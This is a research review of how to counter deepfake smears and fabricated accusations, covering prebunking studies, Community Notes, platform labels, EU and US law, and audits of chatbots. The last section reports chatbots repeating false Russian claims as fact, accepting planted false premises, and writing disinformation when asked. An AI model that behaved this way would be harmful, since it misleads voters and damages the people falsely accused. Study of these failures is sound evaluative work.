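On the first day, the target may have no confirmation to cite. The target can then send only the first sentence to people who ask about the video, name whoever is checking it, and add the second sentence once the real man has spoken.

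## Experiments on warning people in advance

A denial or fact-check may come too late for someone who votes on the day a fake appears, but a warning the week before might help. Psychologists have tested such warnings, known as prebunking, on tens of thousands of people, mostly with misleading posts and election rumours but seldom with fabricated video.

### How inoculation works

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which compares resisting persuasion to resisting a disease. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight off the real one. A psychological inoculation does something similar with manipulation:

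- A forewarning tells people that somebody may try to mislead them, so that they feel some threat and pay attention.
- A weakened example shows what the attempt might look like, in a form too mild or silly to persuade anyone.
- A refutation explains what is wrong with the example, so that people can use the same explanation later.

An election office worried about fake witnesses might warn voters to expect them and play a clip in which an obviously invented neighbour accuses a cartoon character of theft. It could then point out that the neighbour's social media account is two days old and that nobody has confirmed who he is.

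Some prebunks address a single claim. A writer might warn people that they will hear officials are throwing away postal ballots, then describe how officials store and count the ballots. The writer has to guess the claim correctly and have facts that refute it. Other prebunks address a technique, such as using angry language to distract readers from weak evidence. These work even when nobody knows which falsehood is coming, but viewers have to notice the technique themselves, perhaps days later and in a post about something else.

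### Short videos about manipulation techniques

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, reported seven preregistered studies of videos about five manipulation techniques. Each video lasted about a minute and a half and used harmless, funny examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

In six online experiments with nearly 6,500 people, participants watched either a neutral video or an inoculation video warning about a manipulation technique, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post was randomly chosen to either use that technique or cover the same subject neutrally. The researchers mainly measured discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. Distrusting every post equally does not raise this score.

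The table shows how much the videos improved discernment in the first five experiments, in standard deviations. The figures in brackets could be due to chance.

| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | (0.10) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
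| Scapegoating | 0.28 | (0.10) | (0.11) |
| Attacking the person | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Viewers improved most on the question closest to what they had been taught. An improvement of 0.45 would put about two-thirds of the people who watched the video on personal attacks above the average person in the control group. Their decisions about sharing improved less than half as much.

A personal attack is the technique most like a smear, but a lesson about personal attacks doesn't fit a fabricated accusation very well. Attacking a person instead of their argument is misleading because the personal detail is usually irrelevant. But if a candidate really had abused a pupil, voters would be right to care, so they need to know whether it happened.

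In the seventh study, the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and almost a million people watched one of them. Within a day, YouTube showed 30% of these viewers a single question about which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline claimed that the country must choose between better schools and less street crime. In total, 22,632 people answered, about half of them in a matched group that had not seen the advertisement.

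Those who had seen it did better, but only by 0.09 on an effect-size measure called Cohen's h, or at most four or five more correct answers per hundred people. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Only about one in 25 of the viewers who got a question answered it, and they may have been more attentive than the rest.

In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos from a campaign that had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. They surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over. One video was about discrediting opponents, and the test posts included one telling readers not to trust an economist on inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving.

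The effects were small, from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. The 50-second versions made people rate manipulative posts as more manipulative without clearly raising their suspicion of ordinary ones. Goldberg, who worked on this study and the earlier one, is at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Google owns YouTube, so it had an interest in the results, though the researchers preregistered their plans.

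### Whether the videos change what people share

Recognising manipulation in a survey matters less if people still share it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reported two preregistered field studies on Twitter, now X. The researchers ran a 30-second video about emotional language as an advertisement aimed at followers of accounts that had posted something Twitter's volunteer fact-checking programme classed as misinformation. A comparison group got a video about how children learn.

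The researchers expected viewers to post less angry and fearful material and fewer links to unreliable sites, but found no change. In the first study, 0.47% of the links each group posted went to unreliable sites. In the second, the few clear differences in emotional language were the opposite of what the researchers expected, probably by chance.

Few people in the treatment group saw the video, so these results don't show that it failed. To protect privacy, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users saw a video. So only about 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had watched it, and nobody knew which ones. If the video had cut its viewers' angry posts by 10%, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.75%.

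The researchers also compared posts from before and after the campaign began, using periods from an hour to several days on each side. The results changed with the length of the period, and even reversed, so anyone who chose the period after seeing the data could have reported a success.

Even a perfectly delivered video would probably have less effect on a platform than in a survey. Survey participants answer a direct question about manipulation minutes after the lesson, while platform users are not asked one. Roozenbeek and colleagues list several conditions that must hold before a video can change anyone's sharing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 viewers sometimes share false posts, but only 20 do so by mistake. The other 80 do it to help their side or out of habit, which earlier research suggests are more common reasons than mistakes. If ten of the 20 pay attention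 to the video, and three of those ten see a false post before the lesson fades, at most three viewers in 1,000 will change what they share. Losses at each step could easily make a real effect too small to detect.

People who share a fake accusation to hurt a candidate they dislike may not care whether it is true, so a lesson in spotting manipulation is unlikely to stop them. But most people who see a smear never share it, and the target can still lose a job or a vote because of their opinion. Researchers can't tell from data on sharing whether an advance warning changed what those people believed.

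### Facts and forewarnings about elections

Prebunks of a single claim can work well when there are facts to include. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* reports online experiments in four EU countries. Both prebunks and debunks roughly halved the odds that people strongly agreed with a false claim.

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested prebunks of voter fraud claims. Before the 2022 US midterms, some participants read that Republican judges and officials had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud in 2020. Others read a prebunk that warned them to expect false claims and described how officials protect elections. A control group read something unrelated.

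In the control group, 71.8% accepted that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 75.4% of those who read the prebunk and 76.1% of those who read about the Republicans. Among Republican participants, the Republican sources raised the figure from 32.5% to 43.8%, while the prebunk raised it to 38.5%. But the prebunk's effects persisted somewhat better, and some were still detectable in December. In a similar experiment in Brazil, the prebunk did better on most measures than statements from allies of Jair Bolsonaro, the losing president.

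The researchers then ran another US experiment to find out which part of the prebunk mattered. Some participants read the facts with the forewarning and others read the facts alone. In the control group, 19.5% believed false statements about elections, compared with 12.3% of those who read the facts with the forewarning and 10.6% of those who read the facts alone. Only the version without the forewarning measurably improved confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud, but when the two versions were compared directly, they clearly differed on just one of six measures.

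The facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect. Fogarty explains in the University of Notre Dame's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself", especially when politics is polarised.

Fabricated accusations are harder to prebunk than false claims about voting procedures. Election officials can explain how they check voting machines before anyone lies about it, but a candidate can't publish facts about a crime that nobody has invented yet. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes a tool that drafts prebunks of election rumours from trusted factual material, but very little such material would exist for an invented crime. A newspaper or election office can still describe procedures in advance, such as how reporters confirm that a witness exists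 or where courts publish criminal charges.

### A correction before, during or after the falsehood

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* that corrections worked best after a falsehood rather than before it. They showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines and asked how accurate each was. Participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, beside it, or just after rating it, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

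| When the tag appeared | Change in wrong judgements a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| Beside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

A tag shown after a headline gives readers feedback on a judgement they have just made, and people remember feedback well, particularly when it surprises them. Readers who already know a headline is false may hardly look at it, so they don't connect it with the tag.

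The tag was a single word, so this experiment can't show whether an inoculation with examples and explanations would fail in the same way. Participants also had to read every headline, whereas a real warning may lead someone to skip a video. And the tag came seconds after the headline, while the first fact-checks of the Talarico video came a day later.

In the deepfake experiments, much of the suspicion survived a warning shown before the video. A notice at the end might be easier to remember, and platforms could show both, though nobody seems to have tested this with a fake accusation. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports another comparison of warnings shown before, during and after false headlines. The warnings helped briefly, but political bias returned with time, so platforms may need to repeat a notice to people who saw the fake.

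### Teaching people to spot AI-made images

With fabricated media, people have to judge the recording as well as the claim. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave 1,000 Americans one of five short lessons and compared them with 200 who got none. Everyone then judged ten AI-made still images and five real ones, so the results may not apply to video.

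| Lesson | AI images identified | Real images identified | AI images identified two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written list of common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| The same list with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

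Only the two lists of errors clearly helped. The examples included hands that merged together, a saucer floating under a cup and a reflection that didn't match the man in front of the mirror. After two weeks, no group did clearly better than the people who had no lesson.

The researchers concluded that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive. People who saw the example images did four points worse on real pictures than the control group, and the data fit anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

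A researcher reported in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians.

A lighter approach is an accuracy prompt, which asks people to judge whether one headline is true so that they think about truth before sharing anything else. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, tested one on 525 people in Colombia. The prompt made them less willing to share a false headline about the disease mpox. It had no clear effect on their willingness to share an AI-made video of a dog carrying a baby, which if anything rose slightly.

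As Rojas-Constain points out, people may not care whether a cute video is real, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond to a fake crime confession. Accuracy prompts also rely on people being able to tell true from false once they stop to think, and Geissler and colleagues note that people often can't do this with AI-made images.

### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

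*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 on how general warnings about deepfakes affect the way people view genuine footage. In the first, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say whether this clip was fake.

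The warning raised viewers' suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but it also raised their suspicion of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the increases could be due to chance, so the warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise would have seemed odd. Among those who saw the warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Although the warning about the technology was accurate, it also cut by 14 percentage points the share who correctly agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

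The warning reduced the share of people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the Romney clip was fake from 45.9% to 40.6%. More people were wrong, so the warning did not simply make them cautious.

The warning appeared right above the video, at a time when political deepfakes were rare. News stories that people read days before seeing a video might have a weaker effect. But the generic warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment also weakened belief in a real confession, so the problem isn't limited to one unusual clip.

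Experiments on prebunking therefore have to include genuine footage. Suppose that 60% of people believe a typical fake video and 80% believe a typical real one. After a public campaign, the figures fall to 40% and 60%. A study that showed only fakes would report a 20-point improvement. But belief in real videos also fell by 20 points, so people are no better at telling the two apart.

The campaign could increase the number of mistakes people make. If ten of every 100 videos they watch are fake, they would judge 76 correctly before the campaign (four fakes and 72 real videos) and 60 afterwards (six fakes and 54 real videos).

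The same calculation applies to the lesson with example images. If 10 of every 100 images are fake, the lesson would help people catch about 1.3 more fakes but lead them to wrongly reject about 3.6 more real images, assuming the four-point loss is genuine. The lesson did well in the experiment partly because two-thirds of the images there were fake.

General distrust can hurt the innocent as well as help the guilty. If a forger impersonates a man making an accusation, and the man posts a genuine video saying he never made it, viewers who have learned to distrust video may not believe him.

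### Spotting flaws, recognising the plot and waiting for a source

Lessons about fake accusations could teach three different skills, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Visual flaws are the easiest to teach, but learning to spot them becomes less useful as forgers' tools improve. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found that flaws in AI-made faces and voices lowered the credibility of an educational video, but they made those deepfakes with tools available in 2023. A viewer who has learned to look for odd hands may take a flawless fake as genuine. The training also offers little help when the fake accuser is an actor, as in the Walz video. It could even lead viewers to doubt poor but authentic phone recordings, since viewers found a genuine recording less credible when Wegmann and colleagues added a ghostly blur to it.

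The plot of a fake accusation changes less than the technology used to make it. Storm-1516's videos against Walz and Talarico each showed a supposed former pupil making a serious accusation on camera weeks before an election. Viewers could learn to recognise that plot whether the forger used AI or an actor. The experiments with inoculation videos suggest that people can learn to recognise a pattern, at least for a while, but they did not use fake accusers.

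Teaching voters that a late witness is probably fake carries a serious risk, because they may then dismiss a real one. Real victims also make grave charges, and they sometimes come forward late, perhaps because the person who harmed them has just become prominent. A fairer lesson would focus on details that better distinguish real witnesses from fake ones, such as whether any reporter has spoken to the witness and whether the account existed before that month.

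The third skill is to withhold judgement until someone has confirmed the source. This does not depend on how a video looks or what story it tells, and it protects real accusers better because viewers who are waiting can still be convinced. A voter using this skill would have remained undecided on Tuesday when a new account accused Talarico, and the real pupil's denial would have settled the matter on Wednesday.

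Waiting to judge an accusation near an election helps a guilty politician, and some voters will never come back to check. People may also go from "I don't know" to "it's fake", as some participants seem to have done with the Romney clip. An experiment could test for this by showing people an unconfirmed accusation and later telling some of them that reporters had confirmed it and others that reporters had debunked it. If the lesson worked, most people would be undecided at first and then believe or reject the accusation based on what reporters found.

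### Whether naming an expected accusation spreads it

A prebunk that names a particular accusation may introduce it to people who have never heard it. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and van der Linden and colleagues report that belief increases most in the first few exposures. Hearing an accusation therefore affects belief most among people who are new to it. However, Ecker and colleagues found that corrections of obscure claims generally didn't spread belief in them, though few of those claims could damage anyone's reputation.

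Unlike a correction, a prebunk may warn people about a fake that is never released. Suppose a campaign expects a fake video accusing its candidate of theft and warns 500,000 people, a tenth of whom would see the video if it came out. If the warning lowered belief among those 50,000 by 20 percentage points, 10,000 fewer people would believe the video. But suppose that naming the theft also made one in 100 of the people who don't see the video think worse of the candidate. That would be 4,500 people if the video came out and 5,000 if it didn't.

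On these invented figures, the warning does more good than harm only if the video has nearly a one in two chance of appearing. If careful wording reduces the harm to one person in 500, a chance of about one in ten is enough. Candidates who reveal an attack on themselves before it appears take the same risk. The forger can also respond to the warning by changing the accusation from theft to assault, and the campaign will then have publicised the theft accusation for nothing.

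A prebunk of the plot avoids most of this harm. An election office can warn that forgers sometimes invent witnesses, and explain how to check one, without naming a candidate or a crime. It can also repeat the warning freely, which helps because the benefits wear off. The effect of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours in earlier research, and the image lessons gave no clear advantage after two weeks. The effect of a single warning at the start of a campaign would probably fade by the last week before the vote.

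## Measurements of spread on social media platforms

The break-even calculation also depends on how many people a fake will reach and how many more will see it because of a response. Researchers have tried to measure both with platform data, mostly from X, which displays view counts and publishes the records of its fact-checking programme.

### Counting views of Storm-1516's claims

NewsGuard has tracked Storm-1516's activity in Europe as well as in the United States. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) reports 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026. The claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and drew 274 million views on X alone. In all of 2024, the operation made only 12 such claims about the two countries.

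| Period | False claims | Views | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 12 | 97 million | 8.1 million |
| July to December 2025 | 18 | 147 million | 8.2 million |
| January and February 2026 | 4 | 29 million | 7.3 million |

Average views per claim hardly changed, so total views grew in 2025 because the operation released more claims. A few widely viewed claims also raise the average. In February 2026, forged emails that smeared President Emmanuel Macron drew 20.4 million views, about 70% of the total for those two months. The other three claims averaged under three million views, and the Talarico video got more than 1.3 million.

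The number of posts is a poor guide to the size of the audience. The forged emails spread in 38,000 posts, which averaged about 540 views each. A fake story about the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, got 7.8 million views in four days from only 1,410 posts, about ten times as many views per post. Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, published more videos about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its videos typically reached far fewer people than Storm-1516's claims.

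In an earlier NewsGuard report covering only France, *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe counted five false claims from December 2024 to March 2025, which appeared in 38,877 posts with 55.8 million views. In the previous four months they had found one claim, in 938 posts with 845,000 views. The increase is large, but a single claim is a weak baseline. The two reports also overlap in early 2025, so their totals can't be added together.

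X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the person doesn't read it or play the video. NewsGuard adds up the views of many posts, so someone who follows five accounts that shared a claim may count five times. If each person who saw the forged emails saw them in five posts, and one in ten of those people lived in France, the 20.4 million views would represent about 400,000 people in France. Nobody has published the real proportions, but accounts based in France wrote only about 3% of the posts in the earlier count.

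A view also says nothing about belief, since believers and sceptics add the same amount to the total.

NewsGuard sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits when the threat looks serious. That doesn't make its figures wrong, since X displays view counts publicly. But NewsGuard's analysts decide which claims belong to Storm-1516 and which posts spread them, and nobody can check the totals without knowing those choices.

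### How quickly X's Community Notes appear

Volunteers in Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. X shows a note under the post only when people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

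Requiring agreement makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it takes time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. About 88% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied more than 150,000 notes on posts with images or video. The median AI-made video got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a misleading caption. But about 36% of the AI-made videos then reached a verdict, compared with about 30% of the others. The researchers suggest that visible flaws make it easier for volunteers to agree, an advantage that will shrink as the tools improve. Their data exclude fakes so convincing that nobody wrote a note about them.

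Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, although people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86%, and that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When X's AI writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, X's was first 60% of the time. But half the posts on the broadest list it works from were more than three hours old when they were added.

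Speed helps less with a fabricated accusation, because a good note needs a source. X's AI writer can decline to write one if it can't find enough evidence. On the day the Talarico video appeared, it could have pointed out that the account was new, but it couldn't have cited the former pupil's denial, which no journalist had yet published.

### What happens after a note appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best estimate of how community notes affect engagement with posts and their spread, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts on X from spring 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. X attached a note to 6,757 of them.

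To estimate how each of those posts would have done without its note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts that never got a note but whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. They took the later gap between the two as the effect of the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour, as expected.

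After a note appeared, a post got 46.1% fewer new reposts and 13.5% fewer new views than its synthetic control. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the activity came before the note. The effect on reposts depended heavily on speed:

| Time from post to note | Reposts after the note | Reposts over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% fewer | 24.9% fewer |
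| 12–23 hours | 44.1% fewer | 12.3% fewer |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% fewer | 4.3% fewer |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% fewer | 0.1% fewer |

Views fall less than reposts because a note affects what people do with a post more than whether X shows it to them. The Talarico video got about two-thirds of its views on the first day. A note with the average effect, attached at the end of that day, would have prevented fewer than 5% of its views. But people who saw the video after that would have had the correction beside it, a benefit that view counts don't measure.

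Some research seems to contradict these results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. The studies may have measured different things. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X expanded the programme, and found no drop attributable to the notes. Notes can slow the spread of the posts they are attached to but still make little difference overall if they appear late.

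Getting a note doesn't seem to make people post misleading content less often either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 36,000 pairs of similar posts, one with a displayed note and one without, and tracked what the accounts posted next. Someone who opens an account just to publish one forged video has even less reason to change.

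Ordinary replies arrive much sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the noted posts it examined had a fact-checking reply before anyone proposed a note. Those replies help only people who open them, and the person accused can't control whether the replies repeat the accusation.

### Labels on AI-made posts

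Platforms also label content as AI-made, but they miss many deepfakes. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war" and "trump", then examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified. The median deepfake had 160,000 views.

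The researchers also uploaded 17 harmless files made with ten AI tools. Most of the files carried hidden marks that software can read. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the marks had disappeared. Someone who saves a fake accusation from one site and posts it on another may therefore remove the marks that the second site needs to label it.

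Findings differ on whether AI labels reduce engagement with a post. Carney et al. found that engagement on TikTok fell for posts that disclosed their use of AI. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that the data covered more than 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok.

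Carney and colleagues propose that viewers feel less connected to a creator who uses AI, partly because they assume the creator made less effort. That matters to an influencer, but probably not to the anonymous sender of a smear. A Community Note that explains why a video is fake gives viewers a different reason not to share it. Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest reductions where the note's writer had identified altered media, though they warn that other differences between the posts could explain this.

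### Removing posts and blocking searches

Tracking only the original link to a video can make its removal look completely effective while copies are still spreading. In May 2020, sharing of the original "Plandemic" video, which spread false claims about Covid-19, peaked two days after it took off and fell to zero once YouTube removed it. But users uploaded it again and shared copies on BitChute, another video site, according to *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020).

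Platforms can also make content harder to find by blocking searches. In January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. *‘Taylor Swift’ searches blocked on X after AI porn outrage* reports that one image got 47 million views in the roughly 17 hours before its removal. X then temporarily blocked searches for her name, showing users an error message that didn't mention the images or explain the block.

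X's temporary block on searches for Taylor Swift restricted access to the images without repeating their content, which a public correction can rarely do. But it came days after the most viewed image was taken down, and users could get around it by putting her name in quotation marks, according to Associated Press' *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024). X lifted the block on Monday 29 January. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the block kept from seeing the images, or how many first heard of them from news stories about it.

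Blocking searches would be a worse remedy for a fabricated accusation because it would hide the target's denial and every fact-check along with the fake. Just before an election, it would also hide legitimate news about a candidate. A platform could instead remove only the fake from search results.

### When suppression or correction draws attention

The Streisand effect is the tendency for attempts to suppress something to draw attention to it. In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. She lost, and the coverage brought the site more than a million visitors, according to *Censorship is Futile* (2014).

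The effect can be large but brief. On 3 September 2022, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment, from attacks that knock websites offline. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that worldwide search interest in the forum rose sevenfold and traffic to its main addresses doubled the next day. Both fell sharply after a few days. Even a few days of attention could be decisive for someone accused in a fake video in the last week of a campaign.

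Cloudflare's decision drew wide publicity, but a platform usually draws none when it deletes a video from an obscure account. The famous cases are therefore better evidence of the risk of drawing attention through a lawsuit or a public demand for removal than through a private report to the platform.

Corrections can have a similar effect. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts that received a note more than 47 hours after publication gained 13.6% more new views and 27% more replies than their synthetic controls. Posts with few reposts before the note also often got a small boost. Both findings support the advice to leave obscure or fading fakes alone.

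The extra audience may be small, however, because old posts gain few new views. If a post was going to get another 10,000 views, a 13.6% increase would add 1,360. New likes fell by 22.2%, so the extra views did not bring more approval, and the extra viewers saw the post with the correction note attached. A news report offers less protection if it leads people to look for a copy without the note.

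### Coverage that causes spread and coverage that follows it

Editors tend to cover a fake when it is already spreading fast, so a rise in sharing after an article appears doesn't show that the article caused it. Suppose that people share a video 100 times between 8 and 9 a.m., 200 times in the next hour and 400 times in the hour after that. A newspaper publishes a fact-check at 11, and people share the video 800 times in the next hour. Sharing doubled just as it had before, so these counts are no evidence that the fact-check increased it. Similarly, if the newspaper publishes just as interest peaks, the decline that was coming anyway will look like the result of its fact-check.

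Researchers could estimate how much an article adds to a fake's spread by finding similar fakes that had spread equally fast before the article appeared but got no coverage. If the covered fake got 800 shares in the fourth hour and the others got 500, the article might account for the extra 300. Slaughter and colleagues use this method for notes, and their placebo test would also work for articles. The comparison fails if editors choose a fake for a reason that also makes it spread, such as a famous target, and the researchers haven't accounted for it.

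If a newspaper article caused new attention to a smear, new posts should link to the article or repeat its wording, and searches should rise most where people read that newspaper. Searches for the parody Biden site jumped the day after the *New York Times* printed its address, which suggests that the article caused the rise but doesn't rule out other causes.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. A group of newsrooms could agree to toss a coin whenever their editors were undecided about a fake, and publish at once or wait a day depending on the result. X ran a different kind of trial, in which it showed notes on posts to some users and not others. People who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. That trial missed part of the effect, because when one person doesn't repost something, fewer other people see it.

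Any of these studies would also have to count both the people an article leads to the fake and those who learn of the accusation from the article but never look for the video. Sharing data cover only the first group, although the second may also think worse of the target. The French foreign ministry's X account rebutted the forged Macron emails, but NewsGuard's total doesn't separate views before the rebuttal from views after it, or include people who read the rebuttal.

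### What the law requires

In the United States, the Take It Down Act bans knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which began enforcing this part of the law that day (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (law firm Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can complain through a dedicated website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

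The Act would cover a sexual deepfake of a candidate but not a fake confession or witness statement. Platforms have to remove content only after a request, and they then have 48 hours to do it. The most viewed Swift image reached 47 million views in about a third of that time.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose their deepfakes since 2 August 2026. The disclosure must be visible or audible by the time someone first sees or hears the item. Companies that make generative AI tools must also add marks that software can detect. Tools on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

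The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. A campaign or business that published a fake accusation would have to disclose that it was AI-generated, but a malicious neighbour would not. A foreign operation that hides its identity can ignore the rule.

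Article 50 applies to the makers of AI tools and their professional users, so it doesn't itself require platforms to label what others post. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, doesn't make them compulsory.

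## Tests of chatbots, and what AI companies disclose

Someone who hears an accusation about a candidate may ask a chatbot whether it is true. Other users can't attach a Community Note to the answer, and nobody outside the company can count how many people received it. As NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids*, there is "no post to flag". Researchers therefore ask chatbots about false stories and count the bad answers. The share they find ranges from 5% to more than a third, largely because the studies ask different questions and count different things.

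### How a web search becomes a false answer

A chatbot with web search turns a question into search queries, reads some of the pages it finds and writes one answer from them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC news stories, most of them published within the past day. The best four got more than 90% right. Over 70% of all errors occurred because the search found the wrong page or nothing relevant. Chatbots that found a correct source almost always took the right answer from it.

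This test favoured the chatbots, because a correct article always existed and search engines index the BBC well. On the first day of an accusation, as in the Talarico case, a search may find only the post and its copies, and several copies of one post can look like several sources. The chatbot then reports the accusation as confidently as it would an established fact.

Chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70% when the researchers slipped false details into their questions. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who has watched a fake accuser may well ask such a question, for example why the police never charged the candidate.

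Accuracy also varied by language, from 79% in Hindi to 89–91% in the other five languages. Hindi answers were less accurate partly because they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages, they did worst in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. A smear in a language with few fact-checkers is therefore more likely to go uncontradicted.

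### NewsGuard's audits

In *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (2024), Sadeghi describes an early NewsGuard audit. The company took 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites, many posing as local newspapers. For each story, its staff gave ten chatbots a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request to write disinformation.

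The chatbots repeated the story as fact in 152 of the 570 answers and with a caution in 29, a combined 31.75%. They debunked it in 245 and avoided the question in 144. Some chatbots cited fake whistleblowers' YouTube videos as evidence.

The rate combines two risks. Requests to write disinformation test whether a forger can use a chatbot, and eight of the ten chatbots wrote a news article about one invented whistleblower. The neutral and leading questions are closer to what a voter checking a rumour would ask, so they test whether a chatbot would mislead that voter.

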